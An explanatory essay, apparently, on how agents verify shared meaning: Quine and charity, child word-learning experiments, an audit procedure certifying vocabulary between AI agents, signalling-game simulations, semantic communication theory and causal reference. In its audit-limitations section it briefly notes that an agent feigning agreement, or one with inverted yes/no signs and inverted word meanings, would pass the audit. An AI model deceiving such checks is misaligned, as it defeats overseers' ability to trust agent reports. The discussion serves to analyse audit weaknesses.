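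N. L. Wilson, from whom Quine took the term "principle of charity", had proposed that a name refers to whichever individual makes the most of the speaker's statements true. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, went further, holding that anyone interpreting a speaker must assume that the speaker is largely rational and mostly right about the world. Many philosophers found this implausible. Jackman defends it, arguing that critics misdescribe the principle and that interpretation itself gives reasons to adopt it.

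In the lamp case, charity helps an interpreter choose between two explanations. An operator with a window might say "ba" whenever the lamp is red because it means red and sees colours correctly, or because it means green and is wrong about every colour. Charity supports the first explanation. It cannot settle which meaning is right in the rabbit case, because the man's answers are equally true under every row of the table. Charity is also a presumption rather than a finding. An interpreter who applies it too freely will explain away real mistakes, for example by concluding that an operator that sees colours wrongly has merely learned the words differently.

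### Guessing alike

Psychologists have asked how children solve the linguist's problem. When an adult points at something and says a new word, a child could take the word to mean the thing's colour, weight, material or parts. Markman (1991), in *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, argues that not even an intelligent adult could learn a word by considering every possible meaning and waiting for evidence to eliminate all but one. Children seem to start by assuming that a new word names a whole object, that it extends to other things of the same kind, and that things usually have only one name. The assumption about kinds differs from how children sort things in general. Bloom, in *Possible names*, notes that children will put a dog with a bone when sorting objects into piles, but look for other dogs when working out what a word means.

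If the linguist and the man both grew up with these assumptions, the linguist's guess of "rabbit" is probably right. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested Quine's related conjecture that children learn to distinguish objects from stuff only by learning the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some water". The experimenters therefore chose children who had barely begun to master that grammar, and taught them invented words.

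The second of their three experiments included 24 children aged about two and another 24 aged about two and a half. On an object trial, the experimenter might show the child a wooden pyramid and say "This is my blicket." The child then had to pick the blicket from two new options, a pyramid of another material and a few chunks of wood. On a substance trial, the experimenter named a substance such as hand cream, arranged in an elaborate shape. The child then chose between the same cream in a different shape and another substance in the original shape.

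When the word had named an object, the two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number on 89 per cent of trials. When it had named a substance, they did so on 32 per cent and mostly chose the match in material. The older children's figures were 91 and 16 per cent. Chance was 50 per cent. The results did not differ reliably between trials where the experimenter used grammar that distinguished objects from substances ("a blicket", "some stad") and trials with the neutral "my". The children were not just following the most striking shape, since adults had judged the substances' shapes more complex than the objects'.

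Toddlers do prefer whole objects to pieces, but not strongly enough to explain the 89 per cent. In a third experiment, 12 other children saw the same pairs without hearing any names and picked one to play with. They took the whole object 65 per cent of the time.

Soja and colleagues make a strong case that children distinguish objects from stuff before they have the grammar for it. Their experiment is weaker evidence against the rabbit-parts interpretation. The children chose an intact pyramid over a few detached chunks, but a child who took "blicket" to mean an undetached part of such a thing would have made the same choice. Ruling out that interpretation requires a further premise, that human beings don't naturally think in undetached parts. That premise is very plausible and resembles Lewis's idea that some classes are more eligible to be meant than others, although Lewis put the constraint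 in the world and the psychologists put it in the learner.

The bias towards objects lasts into adulthood. Aslin and Wang (2021), in *A distributional perspective on the gavagai problem in early word learning*, first checked whether children pick it up because parents seldom mention properties. That does not seem to be the reason. In recordings of six families, four of the most common property words ("big", "little", "good" and "red") turned up 1,054 times, compared with 1,411 for "baby", "ball", "book" and "mommy". The researchers then taught adults invented words for objects and their properties, in seven different mixtures. Even when nearly all the words named properties, people learned the object names easily and learned the property names no better than before. They readily applied object names, but not property names, to new examples.

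Two people who share the bias will often guess alike, so checking by pointing is much more reliable between people than Quine's logic alone would suggest. But if the speaker meant "furry", the shared bias may lead ten listeners to agree that the word means "rabbit". An agent that isn't human may not have the bias. Aslin and Wang think infants most likely have it because they can't take in an object's details while someone is rapidly naming it, and a robot or a program need not have that limitation. So the watcher would need some evidence that the operator has the bias before relying on it.

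### An audit for software agents

Most software agents don't check meanings at all. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 protocols that AI agents use to exchange messages, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent. The protocols deliver messages reliably and ensure that they are well formed, but offer little help in confirming that sender and receiver understand them the same way. For example, an agent told to book a flight to Springfield will receive the instruction intact, but nothing in the protocol makes it ask which Springfield. Older agent languages such as KQML did define meanings formally, but their handcrafted vocabularies proved too rigid for wide use.

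The test that Schoenegger and colleagues propose is Quine's linguist turned into an auditing procedure.

1. The operators of the two agents choose a set of events that both can observe, such as images, transactions or posts awaiting moderation. Each event has a public identifier, so that anyone can look it up.
2. For each word, an auditor puts a sample of events to both agents. Each agent returns a verdict: assent, dissent or neutral.
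3. The auditor enters every verdict in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, with the agent, the event and the word. Outsiders can repeat all the later calculations from it.
4. The auditor counts the events on which both agents gave a definite verdict, k, and those among them on which one assented and the other dissented, c.
5. From c and k the auditor calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction. The auditor also calculates coverage, which is k divided by the number of events on which at least one agent gave a definite verdict.
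6. If the bound is no higher than a chosen limit and coverage reaches a chosen floor, the word enters the certified vocabulary.

The agents then use only certified words for decisions on which they must agree. They may still use other words for exploring or for low-stakes conversation.

The bound is the Wilson bound mentioned earlier. If p = c/k is the observed rate, it is

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k).

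With no contradictions, p is zero, the square root reduces to z/2k, and the top line becomes z²/2k + z²/2k = z²/k. Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the short formula used earlier, z²/(k + z²). At 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 5.04 per cent after 51 clean comparisons and 4.95 per cent after 52, so a 5 per cent limit requires 52. The same limit requires 87 comparisons if there is one contradiction and 118 if there are two.

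### How good the guarantee is

If the agents contradict each other on a word exactly 5 per cent of the time, the probability of finding no contradictions in 52 comparisons is 0.95⁵², or 6.9 per cent. A 95 per cent test should pass such a word no more than 5 per cent of the time, so the stated confidence is only approximate. With 59 comparisons the probability falls to 4.8 per cent, which is why the exact test requires 59.

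A more serious weakness is how Schoenegger and colleagues state the guarantee. They write that if a word passes, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that its true contradiction rate is within the limit. But the calculation controls how often a bad word, one over the limit, passes. The share of bad words among those that pass also depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose two agents share 1,000 words, contradict each other 6 per cent of the time on 950 of them, and never do so on the other 50. About 4 per cent of the 950, or 38 words, will get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction. The 50 good words will also pass, so bad words will make up 43 per cent of the certified vocabulary.

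The unreliable words that pass in this example have mismatch rates only just over the limit, and much worse words hardly ever pass. A word with a 20 per cent mismatch rate would pass all 52 comparisons about once in 100,000 attempts. The audit is therefore good at keeping out serious misunderstandings, but two agents that began with a mostly unreliable vocabulary shouldn't read "95 per cent" as the chance that any given certified word is safe.

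### What the audits achieved

Schoenegger and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated agents with six colour words. They used 400 events for the audit and another 600 to measure how often the agents disagreed afterwards. They added noise that neutralised 5 per cent of verdicts and reversed 1 per cent of the rest. They then tested the procedure on two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on 150 content-moderation examples with a different mix of labels so that the two would apply different policies.

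| Agents | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words | Words certified, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, same policy | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 on average |
| Simulated, some words drifted | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 on average |
| Simulated, unrelated policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 on average |
| Two trained language models | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2 |

The floor of about 2 per cent comes from the noise. Two identical agents that each reverse 1 per cent of their verdicts at random will contradict each other on just under 2 per cent of events. Even these agents, which meant the same thing by every word, lost more than two of their six words on average.

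In 95 of the 100 runs with unrelated policies, no word passed, so the agents avoided misunderstanding each other only because they had no words to use. This makes the drop from 40.7 to 1.8 per cent less impressive than it looks, though it appears to be the best result in the table. An empty vocabulary is still the right outcome for agents that have nothing in common.

A milder version of this happened to the language models. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. "Harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" all failed, and two moderators probably couldn't do much of their job without them. The evidence is also thin, because the final comparison used only 50 events. The two certified words were therefore compared at most 100 times, so a contradiction rate of 2.6 per cent amounts to two or three contradictions.

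A lower limit makes the shared vocabulary more dependable but smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a limit of 2 to 5 per cent where safety is at stake and 10 to 20 per cent for exploratory work.

### When a certified word changes its meaning

A certificate describes the agents as they were on the day of the audit. Retraining, a new instruction or a change in the cases they handle can alter how either one uses a word. Quine allowed for this by tying every stimulus meaning to a speaker and a date. In software, an update that reaches only one of the agents can be enough. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on industrial AI agents, reports from its own tests that on one platform nothing prevented one agent from using version 1 of a factory's list of stations while another used version 2.

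Schoenegger and colleagues propose repeating the audit on fresh events at regular intervals and withdrawing any word that no longer passes. They simulated this over 50 rounds, changing one agent's use of a word at round 10. When the certified vocabulary was left unchanged, disagreement rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Repeated audits brought it back to about 2 per cent, but the average vocabulary shrank from 4.4 words to 3.5.

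The researchers propose a way to recover lost words through renegotiation, which they call a sketch. The agent with more definite verdicts on record for a word counts as more entrenched, and the other agent adopts its usage. The auditor then tests the word again on new events. In the simulation, this brought the vocabulary up to 4.0 words. Entrenchment is a rough criterion, since the agent that has used a word more often may have used it badly.

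### What the audit takes for granted

Event identifiers are symbols too, so agents can disagree about what they refer to. If "event 17" is a photograph of a red lamp for one agent and of a green lamp for the other, the auditor can't learn anything about their words by comparing their verdicts on it. *The Semantic Training Gap* describes a real case of inconsistent identifiers, where agents could call one place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". Mismatched identifiers usually make agents seem to contradict each other when they don't, so the likely result is that the auditor rejects a word the agents do use the same way. They can hide a misunderstanding only if the agents' words are also mismatched in a way that happens to cancel out the mismatch in identifiers. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files would show whether both agents had received the same photograph, but not whether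 they had looked at the same part of it.

The agents must also share the signs for yes and no. If one agent had swapped only these signs, the two would contradict each other on every definite verdict, and an auditor would soon guess why. An agent that has swapped yes and no and also takes every word for its opposite is more dangerous, because it would pass every audit. Asked whether a harmless post is "benign", it understands "harmful", means no, and reports "assent". Quine's linguist had some protection against this because he could watch whether the speaker was calm or annoyed, but the ledger contains only verdicts.

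Neutral verdicts are more likely to hide a mismatch, because they never count as contradictions and the simulations required coverage of only 10 per cent. Suppose the agent that calls any concern "high-risk" assents on 520 events, while its partner, which reserves the word for severe cases, assents on the 52 worst and stays neutral on the other 468. The 52 clean comparisons give coverage of exactly 10 per cent, so "high-risk" is certified even though one agent applies it ten times as often as the other. A higher minimum would catch this but would also reject more words that agents seldom use.

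Agreement on every sampled event doesn't show that two agents have the same concept. Quine's example was an American coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. One collector might call it an Indian nickel because of the head, and another might call it that because of the buffalo. They would agree about every genuine coin and disagree only about a fake with the wrong back. An audit can't detect rules that diverge only outside the tested cases, and an agent that feigns agreement can also pass it.

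Finally, the agents can combine certified words into phrases that nobody has tested. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but still differ over "high-risk", because one could take it to mean that harm is likely and the other that the harm would be grave. Errors also accumulate over longer chains of reasoning, because the 5 per cent limit applies to each word separately. If a decision depends on ten words, and the agents contradict each other on each word 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they will contradict each other on at least one word about 40 per cent of the time.

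## Checking by acting together

Two agents that can't look at the same events can still find out whether something they did together worked. In the lamp game they can use the chime, which doesn't depend on what an answer means. But the chime also sounded every time for the operator whose two mistakes cancelled out, so agents can succeed without understanding each other.

### How a convention can arise without a language

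The watcher and the operator are playing a game that Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, used to explain how signals could acquire meanings among agents with no earlier language in which to agree on them. Both agents receive the same payoff:

| | Switch up | Switch down |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp red | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp green | 0 | 1 |

The watcher needs a rule that gives a word for each colour, and the operator needs one that gives a switch position for each word. Each has four possible rules, which makes sixteen combinations. Only two succeed every time. In one, "ba" goes with red and up, and "ku" with green and down. In the other, the words are swapped. Philosophers call these two combinations signalling systems. Two other combinations always fail, and the remaining twelve succeed half the time if the colours are equally likely.

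The payoffs don't favour either signalling system, so which one the agents use is a matter of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts driving on the right, a convention in the United States, with eating and sleeping, which everyone does but nobody would call conventions. Once both agents use the same signalling system, neither can gain by changing its own rule alone.

The agents can reach one of these systems without discussing it. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a common model of how they could learn one from rewards. The watcher has an urn for each colour, and each urn starts with one "ba" ball and one "ku" ball. The operator has an urn for each word, and each starts with one "up" ball and one "down" ball. Each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. If the act succeeds, each agent adds another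 ball of the kind it drew to the same urn.

Suppose the lamp is red, the watcher draws "ba" and the operator draws "up". Each draw had a probability of 1/2, and after the success each has a probability of 2/3, so the chance that the pair will do the same at the next red lamp rises from 1/4 to 4/9. As such successes accumulate, the words can come to carry one bit of information about the lamp, although they carried none at the start.

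Learning doesn't always lead to full communication. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, found that when one of two states is more common, evolution can leave a population with signals that carry no information. This becomes more likely as the difference in frequency grows. According to Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, populations can also settle on partial communication.

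These failures matter to an agent that uses success as a check. If the lamp is red in nine rounds out of ten, an operator that ignores the words and always leaves the switch up will hear the chime just as often. The watcher should therefore compare the success rate with what the operator could achieve without listening, or look only at the green rounds.

### Words learned in a shared scene

The Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels used games like this to study how artificial agents, including robots, could develop their own words. In his Naming Game, as Kondylidis and colleagues describe it, agents use words to refer to objects by properties such as colour, and keep the words that work. The agents end up with a common vocabulary that they interpret in similar ways.

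Two agents can succeed in one scene even if they use a word for different categories. If one robot says "wabo" to mean red and the other takes it to mean leftmost, they will succeed as long as the only red block is also the leftmost one. Once another block is leftmost, they will fail, which gives them a reason to adjust.

People can also build a set of signs from nothing. The psychologist Bruno Galantucci had pairs of participants coordinate their movements through a map of rooms, though each participant could see only part of it. They could communicate only through a modified seismograph. Some pairs numbered the rooms, some signalled the rooms' coordinates, and others drew the rooms' features. The two members of a pair came to read their signs the same way. Results like this encouraged researchers to treat successful coordination as evidence of shared interpretation. But both players were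 moving around the same map, so they shared much more than a signal and a reward.

### Misunderstandings that succeed

Kondylidis and colleagues simulated agents that had no shared scene. In each round, one agent saw whether a lamp was red or green and sent a signal to another agent in a separate environment. Without seeing the lamp, the second agent opened or closed a switch, and the first never saw which it did. Both gained a point if the act fitted the lamp's colour and lost one if it did not. Neither agent was told which act fitted which colour, because they could have used that to work out what they had not seen.

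The agents started without any words and took turns sending and receiving. Each kept a running total of the rewards it had received for each signal-colour pair as sender and each signal-act pair as receiver. It favoured the pairs with the highest totals and invented a new signal when it had none that suited the colour it saw. It forgot any signal it had not used in its last 20 rounds. The agents also chose signals and acts at random, 20 per cent of the time at first and then less and less often until halfway through the first phase.

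Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, in two phases of 10,000 rounds each. In the first phase, the agents could settle on a way of communicating. In the second, the researchers tested that system with new partners. Throughout, they recorded how often the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal, and scored how similarly the agents used their signals.

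| Agents | Average reward | Receiver did what sender would have done | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | 0.48 |
| The same two after a third joined | 0.80 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Three agents who all interacted | 0.99 | 98% | 0.98 |
| The same three after a fourth joined | 0.99 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never interacted | 0.99 | 50% | 0.68 |
| The same three after those two began to interact | 0.71 | 69% | 0.76 |

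Because agents lose a point for each failure, an average reward of 0.80 means that they succeeded in 90 per cent of rounds, not 80. The figure of 49 per cent is an average across very different runs, not the result of a typical pair. In about 40 per cent of runs the receiver almost always did what the sender would have done, and in about another 40 per cent it almost never did. The reported standard deviation, 0.49, is close to the largest possible for that average, so even more of the runs may have ended at one extreme or the other.

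Two agents that read every signal in opposite ways can succeed in every round. Suppose that up fits red and down fits green:

| Lamp | Sender | Word | Receiver | Switch | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Agent 1 | "ba" | Agent 2 | up | 1 |
| Green | Agent 1 | "ku" | Agent 2 | down | 1 |
| Red | Agent 2 | "ku" | Agent 1 | up | 1 |
| Green | Agent 2 | "ba" | Agent 1 | down | 1 |

Agent 1 sends "ba" for a red lamp, but when it hears "ba" it moves the switch down, which is right for green. It can't notice the conflict because it never sees the lamp and the switch at the same time, so it never learns that down is right for green. In effect, the two agents use a different language in each direction. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding.

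Reading "ba" differently does the agents no harm until one of them draws a conclusion by assuming that they read it the same way. If agent 1 assumes this, it will conclude that agent 2 has been moving the switch down for red lamps and that down is therefore the right position. If agent 1 then has to handle a lamp and switch alone, it will get every round wrong.

### Why three agents are different

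Kondylidis and colleagues conclude from their simulations that three agents who all interact will come to share their interpretations. A short derivation shows why. Let g be the correct rule, which gives the right switch position for each colour. Let s₁ be agent 1's sending rule, from colours to words, and r₁ its receiving rule, from words to positions, and so on for the other agents. Agent 1 succeeds in sending to agent 2 when, for both colours x,

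r₂(s₁(x)) = g(x).

With two agents, the only other requirement is r₁(s₂(x)) = g(x). Like the first equation, it relates one agent's sending to the other's receiving. Neither equation relates an agent's sending to its own receiving, so agent 2 can send "ba" for green even though agent 1 sends it for red. If the two directions settle independently, they will agree in about half the runs, which is close to what the simulations found.

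Now suppose agents 1 and 2 both succeed in sending to agent 3. Then

r₃(s₁(x)) = g(x) = r₃(s₂(x)).

Agent 3 must respond differently to the two words, or it would fail for one of the colours. It can therefore give agents 1 and 2 the same response only if they sent the same word, so s₁ = s₂. If agents 2 and 3 both succeed in sending to agent 1, then s₂ = s₃ by the same reasoning, and all three have the same sending rule. Agent 2 responds correctly to agent 1's words and uses the same words itself, so it would also respond correctly to its own messages. The same is true of the other agents.

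Adding a third agent doesn't guarantee that all the agents use symbols the same way if some pairs never interact. If agents 1 and 2 each talk to agent 3 but never to each other, their success with agent 3 shows that they share a rule for sending and a rule for receiving, but those two rules may not match. Agents 1 and 2 could both call a red lamp "ba" while agent 3 calls it "ku", as long as agent 3 has learned to read "ba" as red and the other two have learned to read "ku" as red. If agent 1 then sends "ba" to agent 2 for a red lamp, agent 2 will move the switch the wrong way.

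This explanation also predicts the size of the drop. Three agents have six sender–receiver pairings. If agents 1 and 2 use the opposite words from agent 3, the four pairings that involve agent 3 succeed and the two between agents 1 and 2 fail. The average reward is then 4/6 − 2/6, or 1/3. If this happens in half of the runs and the other half achieve the full reward of 1, the average is about 0.67. The simulated agents achieved 0.71. In a version with four agents, split into two groups whose members at first talked only to the other group, the same calculation again gives 0.67, and the agents achieved 0.68. So even after 10,000 more rounds, hardly any of the misaligned populations seem to have recovered.

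When a new agent joined a misaligned pair, at most four of the six pairings could succeed as long as everyone kept to two words, so the average should again have been about 0.67. It was actually 0.80, so some populations partly recovered. They may have done so by adding words, since agents in this experiment finished with an average of 2.75 words each.

Kondylidis and colleagues say that every agent must be able to interact with every other, but the derivation requires less. Five agents in a ring, each talking only to its two neighbours, would also have to share a rule if they always succeeded. Agents 1 and 3 must share a rule because both send to agent 2. The same reasoning links 3 with 5 through agent 4, 5 with 2 through agent 1, and 2 with 4 through agent 3, which connects all five. In a ring of four, it links agent 1 only with agent 3 and agent 2 only with agent 4. A large population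 needs just one trio whose members all interact successfully with each other. As Kondylidis and colleagues point out, any other agent that succeeds with a member of the trio can then be presumed to share the trio's interpretation.

Two agents could also do without a third agent if at least one of them knew which switch position fitted which colour. That agent could make sure its own sending and receiving were consistent, and its partner would have to match both.

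The derivation assumes that words are scarce. If every agent had its own private pair of words for red and green, each could learn to respond to the others' words and never hear its own. Their success would then not show how an agent would respond to the words it sends. The simulated agents were unlikely to end up this way, because they forgot unused words and the groups of three finished with an average of 2.12 words.

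Kondylidis and colleagues got the same pattern with three colours and three acts, and also with payoffs that made one colour matter more than the other. They have not yet tried this with people. The derivation holds however the agents learn, but only if they succeed every time. It also applies only to the connection between the lamp, the word and the switch. Three perfectly aligned agents could still differ over whether "ba" means "the lamp is red" or "move the switch up", because in this game the two always go together.

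### A search through possible interpreters

The simulated agents invented their words together. An agent has a harder problem when it meets a stranger who already has a finished language. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan approached this problem in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), an early version of work they published in 2008. They imagined radio contact between Alice, an extraterrestrial, and Bob, a human who shares no language with her.

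Juba and Sudan noticed that Bob could never be sure he had the correct translation, because one that swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise" could go unnoticed. They concluded that an interaction must count as a success if nobody could distinguish it from one. But this isn't enough to define success, because Bob also can't distinguish between two Alices who both stay silent, and nobody would call that a successful conversation. So they asked what Bob hoped to gain from talking to Alice.

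In their first version, Bob has a problem that is too hard for him to solve, but he can check an answer. Suppose he wants two factors of 8,051 and has a list of possible interpretations of Alice's signals. One interpretation turns her reply into 71 and 113. Bob multiplies them, gets 8,023 and rejects that interpretation. Another gives 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051. He now has his answer and doesn't need to trust Alice or know what her symbols mean to her.

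Juba and Sudan proved that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that many of these are far too hard for Bob to solve by himself. He can check Alice's answers with an interactive proof, a series of partly random questions that are very likely to expose a false answer. If he misinterprets Alice, he may waste time, but he will almost never accept a false answer.

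Some of the possible interpreters may never finish, so Bob runs them in phases instead of running each one to the end. In the third phase, for example, the first interpreter gets four units of time, the second gets two and the third gets one. The next phase doubles each allowance and adds a fourth interpreter. If Alice can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and somebody could get her help regardless of what has already passed between them, Bob will eventually reach an interpreter that works. For any problem outside PSPACE, and any method Bob might use, there is an Alice who would help someone else but from whom Bob would fail to get the right answers.

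Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended this from computation to goals in general. A user wants to achieve something in the world and needs a server's help, as a computer needs a printer to print a page. An imaginary referee observes the world and rules on whether the goal has been achieved. The user can't necessarily see what the referee sees, so it needs a test of its own, which Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. The test must meet two conditions:

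- safety: if the user is failing to achieve the goal, the test eventually signals failure, and keeps doing so for as long as the failures continue;
- viability: with a suitable server and a suitable way of talking to it, the test stops signalling failure after a finite time.

A test that always signals failure is safe but not viable, and the reverse is true of one that never does. The theorem is that if every server in some class would help a user that talked to it in the right way, and the user could safely sense that it was being helped, then a single strategy will achieve the goal with all of them. The user picks an interpretation, acts on it and moves to the next one when the test signals failure. With an unfamiliar printer, the user would try one file format after another and look at what came out.

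This avoids the circularity of the watcher's questions, because the user tests each interpretation against the state of the world instead of asking the server what it meant. The user must be able to observe that state, for example by looking at a page to see whether it printed correctly. If it relies on a message reading "page printed", it is depending on the server's words again.

### What the search costs

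Suppose the watcher has ten words for ten colours and the operator has ten switch positions. The words could correspond to the positions in 3,628,800 ways. If each failure ruled out only the interpretation the operator was trying, it might fail 3,628,799 times before it found the right one.

In this case the operator can do much better by learning one word at a time. It needs at most nine failures to find the position for the first word, eight for the second and so on, or 45 in all. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, proved that similar shortcuts exist for a range of simple goals. When each exchange takes a single round and the user can tell immediately whether it worked, finding the right way to talk to a server is the same problem as learning a rule from one's mistakes, so efficient methods for learning certain kinds of rule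 can also be used to communicate efficiently. Juba and Vempala also found that for more complicated rules, knowing only whether an exchange worked probably isn't enough, and the user needs more detailed feedback.

No shortcut works with every helpful server. Goldreich and colleagues consider servers that do nothing until they receive a secret password. Such a server is helpful to anyone who knows the password, but a user who doesn't know it can only guess. In the simplest case, where every round without help counts as a failure, there is some password of ℓ binary digits for which the user will fail at least 2^(ℓ−2) times on average. That is 262,144 failures for 20 digits and about 275 billion for 40.

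Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, reply that a secret password is usually meant to keep strangers out, so it is no objection that strangers take a long time to get in. A server meant to be easy to use is designed with certain kinds of user in mind. Juba and Sudan represent the designer's expectations as a probability distribution over ways of communicating with the server, and the user's guesses as a second distribution. To calculate the agreement between the two, they take the smaller of the two probabilities for each way of communicating and add these up. For example, if the user's distribution gives one way of communicating a probability of 0.7, the server's gives it 0.2, and the distributions have no other way in common, the agreement is 0.2.

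The search is fast when the agreement is reasonably large and the server works quickly with the users it expects. A user that can't decide between two theories of what the server expects can split its guesses evenly between them, which slows the search by only a constant factor. This result is encouraging for two people, or for two computers built by engineers with similar training. It is much less useful to Bob and Alice, who have no obvious reason to find the same languages natural. They would need some similarity before they started, like the children who assume that a new word names a whole object.

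### Whether achieved goals can replace shared meaning

Goldreich and colleagues identify the meaning of a message with what it achieves, an idea they trace to John Dewey and Ludwig Wittgenstein. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls "slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. If the assistant always brings what the builder needs, a hidden mismatch in what they mean by the word seems to make no practical difference. Juba and Sudan had been more cautious in 2007, writing that no one should conclude from Bob's success that he had learned Alice's language, only that he had learned to communicate with her as far as he could tell.

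Human conversation seems to offer some support for settling for less than shared meaning. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, question what they call the socialization hypothesis, the view that people in one community come to have similar concepts because they grow up in similar surroundings and correct each other. They review studies in which people differed noticeably in their answers to questions about words. When participants rated how similar pairs of words were, agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.63, depending on the category. The linguist William Labov found that people differed over whether to call a vessel a cup, a mug, a bowl or a vase as he varied its width, depth and contents and whether it had a handle. People who differ in this way can presumably still hand each other the right vessel when asked.

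These studies show that people differ, but most did not test whether the same people could communicate successfully. People might also have given more similar answers if they had been doing a real task. Kabbach and Herbelot mention one case in which the differences did cause trouble. When designers tried to build computer systems that people could control with verbs, users rarely chose the same word for the same function, with agreement between 0.07 and 0.18. A person who hears an unexpected word can often guess or ask what the speaker wants, but those programs presumably could not.

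Kabbach and Herbelot's experiment used computer models that represent each word by the words that appear near it in a collection of texts. They trained models on different collections, to stand for speakers with different experiences, and looked for ways to make the models' overall structures more similar. They could often do this by selecting features of the two models that did not correlate with each other. They infer that what is distinctive about each speaker's experience can help communication, and that communicating is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. This is possible, but the models didn't converse or carry out a task together, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people.

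The simulations with three agents suggest that a community enforces some agreement. A child who thought "dog" meant any four-legged mammal might get by with a single indulgent parent, who could learn to interpret the mistake. The child would have more trouble with a parent, a neighbour and a teacher who also talk to one another. But this pressure only makes people use words in compatible ways in the situations they share, which they can do while having different ideas of what a dog is.

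Achieving a goal together is a good enough substitute for shared meaning when the goal stays the same. A translation that works for printing letters may fail for photographs, so Goldreich and colleagues call a translation good only for a particular user, server and goal. In the simulations, the misaligned pairs always succeeded together but failed when they had to work with new partners.

The theorem also allows many mistakes. Goldreich and colleagues count an endless series of attempts as successful if only finitely many fail, and they assume that a user can still get the server to do the right thing after any number of wrong instructions. That is reasonable for a printer, where a bad guess wastes a sheet of paper. But a nurse and a pharmacist who interpret a dosage instruction differently can't safely discover the difference by trying one interpretation after another. Even a user that has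 found the right interpretation may not know it, because it can't rule out another failure.

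## Tracing the symbols to their causes

A nurse and a pharmacist who learned an abbreviation from the same hospital handbook have good reason to think they mean the same thing by it, even if they have never discussed it. By similar reasoning, causal theories of reference hold that two agents refer to the same thing by a word if their uses of it trace back, through a suitable history, to the same thing or kind.

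### How a name travels

The American philosopher Saul Kripke described such a history in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Parents name a baby, their friends hear the name, and it spreads "from link to link as if by a chain", a phrase that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes. A speaker far down the chain refers to that person because of where the name came from, whatever she believes about him.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. A friend who tried to work out from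 Luke's answers whom he meant might well pick Gödel by mistake.

Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. To check that another agent uses a name for the same person, an agent would therefore have to:

1. find out where each of them got the name;
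2. follow both chains back until they meet;
3. confirm that at every link since then, the new user kept the old reference.

The tracing can stop where two chains meet, without going back to the original naming, because the chains share everything before that point. The evidence for the first two steps might be registers, dated letters and old dictionaries, or a program's training files. The third step is harder, since intentions leave little evidence and may not be enough to preserve a reference. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used the name for the island. He meant to keep the old reference, but the name has referred to the island ever since.

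### Twin Earth and the experts

In 1975 Putnam applied a similar idea to substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry, and they are exactly alike inside, if we ignore the water in their bodies. Oscar's "water" still refers to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, because those are the liquids they have been drinking and talking about. If they spoke by radio they would agree about everything, and even a perfect comparison of their brains would show no difference.

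A milder version exists on Earth. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who can't tell the two salad leaves apart may both say chicory is delicious while praising different plants.

Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought that "elm" still refers to elms when people like him use it, because they defer to others who can tell the trees apart, and he called this the division of linguistic labour. To check such a word, an agent would have to find out which experts the other agent relies on, get samples of what those experts apply the word to, and compare the samples in a laboratory. This takes the check outside language, but laboratory tests will nearly always show some difference. Tap water contains different admixtures in different towns, and somebody has to decide that these don't make it a different substance, but that being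 XYZ would.

Some philosophers reject Putnam's verdict. Others accept it but say the two Oscars also share a "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside them. On this view, the Oscars mean the same thing in one sense and different things in another.

### Two agents and a common cause

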